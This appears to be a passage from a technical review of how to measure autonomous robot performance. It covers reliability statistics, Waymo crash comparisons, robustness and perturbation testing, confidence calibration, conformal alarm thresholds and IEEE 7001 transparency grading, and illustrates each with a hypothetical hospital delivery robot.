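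They worked in miles instead of hours. If $R$ is the probability of getting through one mile without a failure, then $n$ clean miles give a confidence of $C = 1 - R^n$. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - C)}{\ln R} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999999891} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

Dividing 3 by the human death rate gives the same answer. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

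That is the best case because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate a death rate to within 20%. At the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. A safer car would take even longer to measure because there would be fewer deaths to count. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles without any could give useful evidence about them. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies would need other methods besides test-driving to prove safety before putting the cars on sale.

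### What the crash data now show

Google's project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026 and compares its crashes with those of human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), makes an independent comparison. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and about 222 billion miles that people drove in the same areas and years. The human miles exclude freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time.

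Companies had to report any physical contact to the federal regulator, while human drivers often do not report even crashes with injuries to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Only 22% of the 736 crashes in their sample, which included other companies and cars with a safety driver, met or might have met this standard. Among crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, 64 met or might have met it.

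| Analysis and outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues: police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60–75% |
| Teoh and colleagues: crashes with a nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% | 68–89% |
| Waymo: crashes with any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Waymo: crashes in which any airbag opened | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
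| Waymo: crashes with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals in the last three rows are calculated from Waymo's crash counts, with the human rate treated as exact. The serious-injury figure is based on only about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

These reductions are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The crash rate for human drivers is a bigger source of doubt. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 6.71. The two estimates cover different periods and use different methods. Waymo raises the police figures on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues use police reports for the whole urban area.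 Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The advantage is still large, but its exact size depends on choices like these.

Driverless cars' injury figures also look better because some of the cars are empty. About half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the severity of crashes instead of their frequency, and included every company that reports to the regulator. An injury occurred in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human-driven ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised their share to 44%, closing about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that its cars' airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty seats explain only part of Waymo's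 advantage.

Independent analysts also depend on the companies' own accounts of crashes. Jang had a language model read these descriptions and identify which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. Jang attributes this to how the operators describe the crashes. Teoh and colleagues used human readers, who may be harder to mislead. But their finding that Waymo cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did comes from the same kind of text and is based on only two crashes.

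Neither comparison shows whether driverless cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among the driverless cars. At the human rate in their data, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo has now driven nearly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but their test requires that no deaths occur over that distance, and the human rate they used includes freeways. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

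The results are also weak evidence about other companies' cars. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of the study, notes that the other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Those rates could be very different from Waymo's. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates from track tests and simulation that the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. Detecting a rate that high takes far fewer miles than confirming a very low one.

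A crash rate is also an imperfect measure of failure. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes. Crash rates also leave out failures without a collision, such as a robot taxi that stops in a junction and blocks traffic for an hour.

### Why robots strain the model

The calculations above assume that the robot and its operating conditions stay the same. Zhao and colleagues point out that companies usually update their cars while testing them. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a test supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested, and results from older versions of learned software are probably not reusable because the models are hard to explain. If the hospital robot's 1,000 failure-free hours were spread evenly over five versions, only 200 would belong to the current one. The upper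 bound would rise to 0.015 failures an hour, and the reliability the test supports over a shift would fall from 97.6% to about 89%.

Waymo pools the miles driven under different software releases, since splitting them would leave too few for each, and says that it checks every release separately before using it. Pooling makes sense for measuring how the service has affected road safety so far, but the pooled results are weaker evidence about next month's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a constant rate might still be a fair approximation if a simple safety system, such as a monitor that stops the car, keeps the overall rate low and steady while the learned software changes.

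Failures can also share a cause. Suppose the hospital robot's laser scanner and cameras each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 times. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same obstacle once in a million times. But both may miss a glass door, and then the second sensor adds little protection. An error in one unit can also spread and cause failures in others. Across a fleet, one faulty update or network outage could stop 20 robots at once. Running ten robots for 100 hours each gives 1,000 hours of testing, but if the network works throughout, the test provides almost no evidence about what happens when it goes down. The formula fits attacks even less well, because an attacker can choose when to strike.

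Failures that a supervisor prevents don't appear in the robot's failure record. Most test cars have had a trained driver ready to take over, and Kalra and Paddock describe how developers work out afterwards whether the car would have crashed if the driver had not stepped in. The answer depends on how well they can reconstruct what would have happened. Suppose the hospital supervisor pressed the stop button three times during the 1,000 clean hours. If each press prevented a failure, the upper bound would rise from 0.003 to about 0.0078 failures an hour. If she was only being cautious, it would stay at 0.003.

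The number of takeovers is therefore a poor measure of how often the car fails. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, modelled 51 months of takeovers in Waymo's road tests. In their 2020 article, Zhao and colleagues argue that trends in takeovers help a company plan its testing but should not be used to support claims about safety. Takeovers would become rarer if test drivers trusted the car more or paid less attention, even if the car had not improved. Even with no driver inside, Waymo's cars can request information from remote staff in difficult situations.

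Finally, the risk of failure per hour or mile can depend on when and where the robot operates. If 900 of the hospital robot's 1,000 clean hours were at night, only 100 were at visiting time. For visiting time alone, the upper bound is 0.03 failures an hour, which supports a reliability of only about 79% over eight such hours. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in Teoh and colleagues' data happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the crashes involving human drivers. They could not adjust for this difference because nobody had mileage figures broken down by speed limit.

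### Shortening the test with prior evidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out what engineers knew before the road test, such as results from simulation or checks on the emergency brake. Bayesian statistics includes this knowledge. An assessor first states how plausible different failure rates are, which statisticians call the prior, and then revises it using the test results. But few people can justify a complete prior. Zhao and colleagues warn that when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion is very sensitive to the assumptions the assessor invented to complete the prior.

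Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks for less. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below some ambitious goal ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. With no failures in the test, the worst case puts the whole of θ exactly at the goal and the rest of the probability just above the required rate $p$, where a bad robot is hardest to expose. After $T$ clean hours, the confidence that the robot meets the requirement is then at least

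$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon T}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon T} + (1 - \theta)e^{-pT}}.$$

Suppose the hospital wants 95% confidence that its robot fails no more than 0.003 times an hour, and the manufacturer aimed for 0.0001. The number of test hours needed without a failure depends on how confident the assessor was, before the test, that the manufacturer had met its goal.

| Prior confidence that the goal was met | Clean hours needed |
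|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,770 |
| 50% | about 1,020 |
| 90% | about 260 |
| 95% | 0 |

The 3/T rule, which uses no prior, requires about 1,000 hours of testing. A well-founded prior of 90% would cut that by nearly three-quarters, but a sceptical assessor would require more testing than the rule does.

The main objection is that the claim is only as good as the assessor's reasons for being sure at the start. In the last row, an assessor who starts out 95% sure needs no test at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the starting figure on similar systems that passed the same checks, using the share that later proved free of dangerous faults. That may work for a simple emergency brake with a long history, but it is much harder for a new learned policy, which has no such record and which engineers cannot yet prove correct. The method stops an assessor from making extra assumptions, but it does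 not establish whether 90% was a reasonable place to start.

A single failure can also overturn the conclusion. Suppose the assessor with the 90% prior adds that no robot of this kind could fail less often than once in 100,000 hours. If the robot then fails once in the 260 hours, the confidence that the method can guarantee drops from 95% to about 6%. It drops this far because the worst case is now one in which a robot that meets the goal would almost never fail so soon. The drop shows how little the short test had established by itself.

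Later work tries to make more use of old evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes that when a vehicle moves to a new area, its earlier failure-free driving should count at a reduced weight, whereas people tend to count all of it or none. Someone again has to justify the weight. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes staged deployment, which starts small and expands as safe operation raises confidence. A hospital could start with one robot on one ward and add others after each month without a failure. This limits the harm if the prior was wrong, although the decision to deploy the first robot would still rest mainly on that prior.

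## Robustness: how performance holds up in uncertain environments

When a hospital expands from one robot on one ward to a fleet on ten wards, the new corridors may be busier, darker or narrower than those in which the first robot's performance was recorded. Robustness is how well performance holds up under such changes, and it is the part of performance closest to Nahavandi's demand for measurements in uncertain environments. But an environment can be uncertain in several ways, and a measurement that works for one kind of uncertainty may be useless for another.

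### What testers can know in advance

Statisticians call randomness with a known distribution aleatory uncertainty. Suppose hospital records show that the robot meets a crowded corridor on 10% of its deliveries. Testers can't predict which deliveries these will be, but they can crowd the corridor in 10% of trials, so success rates, failure rates and their intervals remain valid. More testing narrows the intervals but does not make any single delivery easier to predict.

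Other uncertainty, called epistemic, comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data. The hospital may never have run the robot on a freshly waxed floor, or may not know how crowded a new wing will be. Testers can measure the success rate on a waxed floor and run more trials to narrow the interval. If they don't know how often each condition will occur, they can't calculate an overall success rate, but it must lie between the rates for the best and worst conditions on their list. The worst rate is the safest one to plan with.

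The robot may also meet conditions that nobody listed, such as a helium balloon drifting at the height of its laser scanner. Testers have no trials of these conditions and so no success rate for them, and the robot may perform worse in them than in any condition on the list. Testers can still estimate how often unlisted problems occur. If 1,000 deliveries pass without one, the 3/T rule, applied to deliveries instead of hours, gives a rate below about 0.3%, as long as the wards don't change. Testers can also check whether the robot detects that something is unfamiliar and whether it stops safely.

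### Changing one condition at a time

In a perturbation test, testers change a condition on purpose and repeat the task. *RoboSnap* (2026) describes a protocol for a real robot arm. The testers move the object about 10 centimetres, add other objects to the table, turn off the room light, cover the table with a cloth, move the camera, or start the arm from a different position. They make one change at a time and keep the instruction and the target object the same, so they can trace any drop in success to its cause. The protocol does not cover combined changes, such as a moved camera in a dark room.

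Suppose the hospital's testers fill the corridors with volunteers, and the robot's success rate falls from 94% in quiet corridors to 71% in crowded ones. The retained fraction is 71/94, or about 76%. If 10% of deliveries meet a crowd, the overall success rate is

$$0.9 \times 94\% + 0.1 \times 71\% = 91.7\%.$$

This average is correct for that mix, but it doesn't show the 71% success rate on crowded trips. Of every 1,000 deliveries, about 83 fail, 29 of them on the 100 crowded trips. In a hospital where half the trips were crowded, the same robot would complete 82.5% of its deliveries. A useful report therefore gives the success rate for each condition, the retained fraction and the worst condition, along with any average.

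Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *NavTrust*, averaged the retained fraction over several changes. If $m_0$ is the success rate with normal inputs and $m_k$ is the rate under change $k$ of $K$, their score is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{m_k}{m_0}.$$

One study tested seven navigation programs in simulated buildings with eight camera faults, such as blur, glare and blacked-out frames. For programs that used a depth sensor, which measures distances, it also tested four faults in that sensor. One program, VLFM, retained an average of 94% of its success rate under the camera faults, more than any other. Two of the depth faults, random noise and reflection, produced a very different ranking. Reflection distorts measured distances when light bounces off corners or glossy surfaces. The retained fractions in the table are calculated from the success rates.

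| Program | Normal success | With depth noise | Retained | With reflections | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETPNav | 56% | 53% | 95% | 53% | 95% |
| WMNav | 55% | 49% | 89% | 47% | 85% |
| L3MVN | 50% | 2% | 4% | 34% | 68% |
| VLFM | 50% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 54% |

A buyer who saw only the camera results would have chosen the program that failed every time its depth sensor was noisy. Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues explain that bad depth readings distort the map a program uses to plan its route.

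The retained fraction can also be high for a robot that performs badly to begin with. A robot whose success rate falls from 10% to 9% retains 90% of its success but fails 91% of the time. In *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a benchmark that tests policies under scene changes, the smallest losses were concentrated in tasks where success was already below 20%. A very high starting score does not guarantee robustness. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared six policies on altered versions of the LIBERO tasks. The policy with the best average on the original tasks fell to 73.91% across the alterations and to 40.22% when the camera moved.

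How well a robot copes with changed conditions depends on the severity of the change as well as its kind. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) tested a policy for household tasks under four kinds of change, each at three levels of severity. One change reduced average success from 73.8% to 55% at the mildest level, 22.5% at the next and 0% at the most severe. Changing where the robot's base started reduced it only to 66.3%, 58.8% and 47.5%. Different lighting barely affected the average, but only because improvements on some tasks offset declines on others. If testers try a single level of each change, the result depends heavily on the level chosen.

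Engineers can also train a robot on the faults used to test it. Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues added small trainable modules to ETPNav and trained them on depth faults, raising its retained fraction under those faults from 0.62 to 0.89. Under camera faults, the modified program's retained fraction was only 0.33. Such training may make a robot more useful, but its subsequent score on the same faults is weak evidence of how it will handle faults it wasn't trained on.

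### Checking what the sensors registered

A large change in a robot's surroundings may only slightly change its camera images. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) describes 80 attempts by four policies on a real arm, half at the original light level and half at about one eleventh of it. The cameras compensated, so the images were barely darker. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the cameras behave than of whether the policies could cope with dark images. Testers should record the brightness of the images as well as the light level in the room, because the light level alone would not have shown that the cameras had compensated.

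A moved camera is harder to compensate for. In *OA-WAM* (2026), testers shifted and tilted the external camera beside a real arm, and the success rates of all three policies fell by between 20 and 50 percentage points on both tasks. The best policy still succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts on one task, though with so few attempts the 95% interval runs from 53% to 89%. In *RoboLab*'s simulated tests, policies tolerated a moved external camera better than a moved wrist camera. The two papers tested different policies and displacements, so their results don't necessarily conflict. They suggest testing hospital robots with a camera bracket knocked out of line.

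Crowding is closer to the hospital robot's everyday work. Bao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations*, simulated a hospital corridor four metres wide with 0.1 or 0.2 people per square metre. When the density doubled, the success rate of their learned policy fell from 88% to 84%, and that of an older, hand-programmed planner fell from 87% to 75%. Each rate comes from 75 runs, and the 95% intervals for the learned policy are 79–94% at the lower density and 74–91% at the higher, so its four-point fall could easily be due to chance.

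The success rate in that experiment is the share of runs without a collision. Even in the successful runs, the time the learned policy spent within 0.8 metres of people rose from 1.98 to 2.55 seconds as the crowd grew. A patient on crutches might reasonably count that as worse performance. A robot can also avoid collisions by staying still, so *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) counts freezing as well as crashing while raising crowd density beyond the training range.

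Poor conditions can slow a robot down before they make it fail. Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues made the camera images dark and noisy on a real robot in a laboratory. The navigation program ETPNav still reached its goal but took 50 steps instead of 25, while a program that relied on the camera alone failed. They do not say how many times they ran each test, so this result is better treated as a demonstration than as a success rate.

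### Searching for the edge of failure

Testers cannot try every combination of conditions. Eight conditions with ten possible values each already give 100 million combinations. An adaptive failure search uses the results of early trials to decide where to run later ones. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, a preprint from a robotics company, describes a search in two stages for a simulated Franka arm that picks up objects and puts them down. A hand-written program controlled the arm. The search worked as follows:

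1. Kim chose eight conditions and a range for each. They were the object's friction, mass, size, shape and balance, the error in the arm's joint positions, the number of obstacles, and the position of the object.
2. In the first stage, Kim ran 10,000 trials spread across all the ranges, using Latin hypercube sampling for the five numerical conditions other than the obstacle count. This method cuts each range into as many slices as there are trials and draws one value from each slice, so that no part of any range goes untested. The arm succeeded in 3,332 trials.
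3. Kim divided each of those five ranges into ten bins and looked for bins with success rates between 30% and 70%. These marked the region in which success turned into failure.
4. In the second stage, Kim ran 10,000 more trials inside that region. About 30% went to slippery objects of at least half a kilogram, for which success changed fastest. The arm succeeded in 6,385 trials.
5. Kim fitted a statistical model to all 20,000 trials to predict the risk of failure from the conditions.

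Testing concentrates on the boundary because trials elsewhere add little information. For example, if the arm nearly always drops a heavy, slippery object, another drop is expected. Each result near a 50% success rate does more to show where the boundary lies.

For friction $\mu$ and mass $m$ in kilograms, Kim's model puts the 50% boundary at

$$\mu = \frac{1.469 + 0.419m}{3.691 - 1.400m}.$$

A 0.1-kilogram object needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.43 for an even chance of success. For a 1-kilogram object, the formula gives 0.82 but Kim's text gives 0.62, so anyone using the formula to set operating limits would need to check the calculation first. The equation is still a more useful kind of result than an average, because an engineer could turn it into a rule about which objects the arm may handle.

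It is less clear how much the second stage helped. Kim judges the risk model by its AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success. Guessing would give 0.5. The model scored 0.780 with both stages, but Kim gives 0.754 both for the first stage alone and for 20,000 evenly spread trials, so some of the gain may have come from running more trials instead of choosing them better. Kim also argues that no model could reach 1, because small variations in timing and starting conditions changed the outcome even when all eight conditions were the same, and estimates a ceiling of 0.85 to 0.90. A better search would not remove this randomness.

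The method for finding the boundary is also rather crude. It examines one condition at a time, so a bin can have a 50% success rate because it mixes easy combinations with impossible ones. All the results come from simulation, but Kim plans 500 trials on a real arm to see whether the boundary is in the same place.

### Why a search does not give a failure rate

The same arm, running the same program, failed in 66.7% of the first-stage trials and 36.1% of the second-stage trials. Neither figure is an estimate of how often it would fail in a factory, because Kim chose the conditions to learn about failure, not to match factory work. Even in the evenly spread trials, Kim spaced friction and mass on a logarithmic scale, which gave low values more trials than a linear scale would have.

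To estimate the failure rate in use, testers have to weight each condition $c$ by how often it occurs there:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{failure} \mid c).$$

If the hospital's testers ran 90% of their trials in crowded corridors to find failures, they would record a success rate of 73.3%, although the robot completes 91.7% of deliveries in normal use. They know how often each condition occurs in normal use, so they could correct the figure by reweighting the results. Reweighting does not work for conditions left out of the trials. For example, Kim's second stage always included at least one obstacle, so it provides no direct evidence about performance on a clear table.

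A search for failures may find none because it looked in the wrong place. The most striking failure in Kim's article appeared when the simulator changed. A learned policy, GR00T N1.6, completed 97.65% of attempts at one set of LIBERO tasks, but in another simulator it completed none of 68 industrial tasks, 20 of which used ordinary lighting, objects and positions. Kim attributes this to differences in the images, physics and objects, but the test changed all three together, so it cannot separate their effects. Kim also rules out a fault in the test setup because a hand-written program completed all 68 tasks. However, that program probably did not need the camera images or the software that converted the policy's outputs into arm movements, so an error in either remains possible.

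### Whether the robot's own confidence is right

Testing beforehand gives a supervisor general figures, but she also needs to know about the delivery in progress. Some robots can estimate their own chance of success. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied this for learned policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They call a policy calibrated if, for every confidence level $c$,

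$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c.$$

For example, the robot should complete 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. This resembles the calibrated trust that Lee and See describe.

Testers usually group the trials by reported confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with its success rate. With $n_m$ of the $N$ trials in group $m$, the expected calibration error is

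$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{success rate}_m - \text{average confidence}_m\right|.$$

Suppose the hospital robot reports 95% confidence before each of 900 quiet deliveries and completes 94% of them. Before each of 100 crowded deliveries, it reports 90% confidence and completes 71%. Its calibration error is only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 19, or 2.8 percentage points, even though it is overconfident by 19 points in a crowd, when the supervisor most needs a warning.

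A robot can have no calibration error and still give no useful warnings. If it reported 91.7% before every delivery, it would be perfectly calibrated for this mix, but its reports would not distinguish risky trips from safe ones. The Brier score penalises this. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The score would be 0.076 for that robot and 0.071 for one that correctly reported 94% in quiet corridors and 71% in crowded ones.

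It is difficult to get a good estimate of a learned policy's chance of success. Some policies assign a probability to each movement they might make next, and Zollo and Zemel use the average probability of the chosen movements as the confidence estimate. *CalVLA* (2026) points out that a robot may keep assigning high probabilities to its movements after its gripper has missed the object. Training a policy to imitate demonstrations teaches it which movement comes next, but does not directly teach it whether the task will succeed. Zollo and Zemel accept that the average is only a proxy for the chance of success, and test how well it works.

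Engineers can adjust poor estimates afterwards. In Platt scaling, they fit a curve to trials with known outcomes and use it to convert each raw confidence into a more accurate probability. The usual curve,

$$g(c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha c + \beta)}},$$

has only two adjustable numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is positive, the curve keeps the trials in the same order, so it cannot help a robot that is just as confident before its failures as before its successes. *CalVLA* tackles that problem by training the policy to be less confident in failed attempts than in successful ones at the same task. *VLAConf* (2026) instead builds a score from what the robot has seen so far and uses Platt scaling to turn it into a probability that the current attempt will succeed.

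Zollo and Zemel ran all their experiments in simulation, and they say much more work is needed before the results can be applied to real robots. They also note that neural networks tend to be worse calibrated on tasks that differ from those in training, so robots may well misjudge their chances of success most in unfamiliar conditions.

### Alarm thresholds with a guarantee

Calibration error measures how good a robot's estimates have been, but a supervisor also needs to know when to step in. Conformal prediction can set an alarm threshold with a guarantee about future runs. It works with almost any score that is higher when a run looks more abnormal.

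Suppose the testers record the highest score reached during each of 99 successful deliveries. They want at least 90% of future successful deliveries to pass without an alarm. They sort the 99 scores and use the 90th smallest as the threshold. If the next successful delivery is like the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). It stays at or below the threshold if it takes one of the first 90 places, which has a probability of 90%. In general, with $n$ scores and an allowed false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in place

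$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The added 1 stands for the new delivery and matters most in small tests. With ten scores, the rule picks the largest. Picking the ninth, because nine is 90% of ten, would guarantee only 9/11, or about 82%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes a failure detector, leaves out this correction and accordingly calls its error level approximate.

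The testers use the highest score from each delivery because an alarm at any moment counts as an alarm for the whole delivery. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls this simple but conservative. The score may naturally rise at certain points, such as when the robot enters a lift, so a single threshold high enough for the lift may be too high for the corridor. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) therefore uses a threshold that changes during the run.

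The guarantee limits false alarms on successful deliveries but does not ensure that the alarm catches failures. An alarm based on a random score would still meet the guarantee, but it would catch only about 10% of failures. The guarantee also applies to successful deliveries as a whole. Only about 8% of the hospital robot's successful deliveries are in crowded corridors, so the alarm could go off on every one of them and still stay within the 10% limit. Testers can avoid this by setting separate thresholds for quiet and crowded corridors, each based on deliveries in that type of corridor.

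The argument assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that they would be equally probable in any order. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but runs from a robot in daily use may not be. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists several things that break exchangeability, including hardware wear and changes in the environment, the operator's behaviour and the sensors. Measurements taken moments apart are also related, so 99 scores from one long delivery cannot replace scores from 99 separate deliveries.

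If the testers recorded their 99 deliveries at night and the hospital then used the robot during visiting hours, ordinary crowds might raise the scores. Far more than 10% of successful deliveries could set off the alarm, and the supervisor might start to ignore it. A shift that lowered the scores would let more failures pass without an alarm.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested failure prediction on a real Franka arm after conditions changed. A small network used the internal state of a learned policy to estimate, moment by moment, the risk that the attempt would fail. The older method trained this network and set its threshold under the original conditions. The new method added attempts with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions. The researchers then tested both methods on attempts with new objects and tasks, different lighting, clutter and altered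 starting positions.

The alarms were scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over nine thresholds. For the policy π0, F1 rose from 0.41 with the older method to 0.54 with the new one. Predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73, since about 58% of the attempts failed. For another policy, π0-FAST, the new method scored 0.81, the older one 0.75, and constant alarms 0.77. F1 doesn't count correct silence during successful attempts, so a constant alarm can score well even though it would be useless to a supervisor. A single well-chosen threshold might also do better than the average of nine. Even so, the π0 results are poor for a device meant to warn people.

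The new method helped because the engineers had guessed roughly what kinds of change the arm would encounter, so it offers little assurance about conditions they did not anticipate. Rajaprakash and colleagues do not assume that the altered attempts are exchangeable with the original ones, so their experiments show an improvement but do not restore the guarantee.

### Noticing the unfamiliar

Engineers can build a detector of unfamiliar inputs from recordings of normal runs, without examples of failure. They choose a measure of how far a new situation departs from those runs, and the detector raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold. *Robot-WATCHDOG* describes two such measures, both based on the objects in the scene. One compares the scene with a model's prediction, and the other measures its geometric distance from normal runs. Conformal prediction can then set the threshold.

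Anomaly detection is one of the few measurements that can help with unlisted conditions, since a detector can register a balloon in the corridor as odd even if nobody anticipated one. Testers can estimate how often the detector works by leaving some conditions out of the engineers' data and introducing them later. But the resulting detection rate applies to those conditions, and the next unexpected one may be quite different.

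A detector of unfamiliar inputs can also raise false alarms and miss real dangers. A new mural in the corridor could set it off without affecting any deliveries, while a glass door might produce ordinary sensor readings until the robot hit it. Testers should therefore report how many failures the detector caught and how many harmless changes it flagged. Combining the detector with other signals may help. Kim describes *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* as pairing such a detector with a measure of the uncertainty in the policy's actions.

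### Robots that assess their own proficiency

A supervisor may want a broader judgement than an alarm provides, such as whether the robot can take blood samples to ward 6 within 15 minutes during visiting hours. In *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, Norton, Admoni and colleagues define proficiency by how likely the robot is to accomplish a task, and to what extent, within a stated time and range of environments, relative to the standard the situation demands. A robot could therefore be proficient at delivering bed linen but not urgent samples.

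The robot can make this assessment before, during or after a task. Beforehand, the hospital robot might estimate a 71% chance of success because the corridor is crowded. Halfway there, it might revise its estimated arrival time after waiting for the lift. Afterwards, it might record that the delivery was late. Norton and colleagues list ways to check these assessments, such as comparing predicted and actual completion times and counting how often people had to intervene.

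They also list accuracy-rejection curves, which plot the success rate on accepted tasks against the share of tasks the robot declines. If the hospital robot declined every delivery through a crowd, its success rate would rise from 91.7% to 94%, but porters would have to carry 10% of the drawers. If it declined 10% of deliveries at random, its success rate would stay at about 91.7%. The difference of 2.3 percentage points measures how much the robot's self-assessment improves on declining at random. The hospital can then decide whether that improvement justifies the extra work for porters.

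Testers need an outside record to check these assessments, as they do for movement, because a robot that unlocks its drawer outside the wrong ward may log a success.

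## Transparency of the decision unit: what people can find out about its choices

An outside record can show that the hospital robot unlocked its drawer at the wrong ward, but not why it chose that ward. Finding out why requires information about the decision unit, the part of the robot whose transparency Nahavandi wants measured. Researchers use "transparency" for at least three properties, and each needs its own measure.

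Suppose a robot has waited by the lift for five minutes, and the supervisor's screen shows "Waiting: lift full". Access concerns what the robot records, including messages like this one, and who can see it. Faithfulness is whether the stated reason caused the action, so this message is faithful only if the robot would have boarded an emptier lift. Understanding is whether the supervisor can tell what the robot is doing and predict what it will do next. One of these can be present without the others, as when a technician can see every log but understands none of them, or a supervisor understands a message that is false.

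### Grading what the robot records and shows

Engineers can grade access to information about a robot's choices with IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the IEEE, an international association of engineers. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard, which defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and in a form meaningful to the recipient.

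A patient and an accident investigator need different information, so the draft grades a system separately for five groups. Each group has a scale from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5, the most that is achievable. An assessor awards a level if the feature it requires is demonstrably present. For users of a robot, the levels are:

1. a manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances;
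2. an interactive visualisation or simulation of the same information;
3. a function that answers "why did you just do that?";
4. a function that answers "what would you do if…?".

The draft standard did not define level 5 for users. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the final standard has five levels for every group, from minimally acceptable to stringent.

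For accident investigators, level 1 is a recording of the robot's surroundings. Level 2 adds a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements. Level 3 adds the robot's high-level decisions and requires the log to follow an open or industry standard. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for visualising the log.

The hospital robot might be graded as follows under the draft. Its features are invented.

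| Group | What the robot or its manufacturer provides | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A manual, and a button that displays the reason for the last action | 1 and 3 |
| Public and bystanders | A spoken announcement that it is a robot, labels on its cameras, and a public notice about the data it stores | 2 |
| Safety certifiers | A description of the system and of how the manufacturer validated it | 2 |
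| Accident investigators | Video, and a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands, movements and decisions in the manufacturer's own format | 2 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | A certified quality management system and an ethical risk assessment | 2 |

The robot logs its decisions, but the log does not follow a shared standard, so the robot does not reach level 3 for investigators. It reaches level 3 for users even though it has no simulation, because the levels for that group are not cumulative.

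Winfield and colleagues work through a similar case, a hypothetical hospital cleaning robot. They ask for level 3 transparency for accident investigators but only levels 1 and 2 for users, because the robot has few behaviours and can indicate them with lights and sounds. A delivery robot may stop for more reasons, including lifts, badge readers and patients, so its supervisor would probably find a "why" button more useful.

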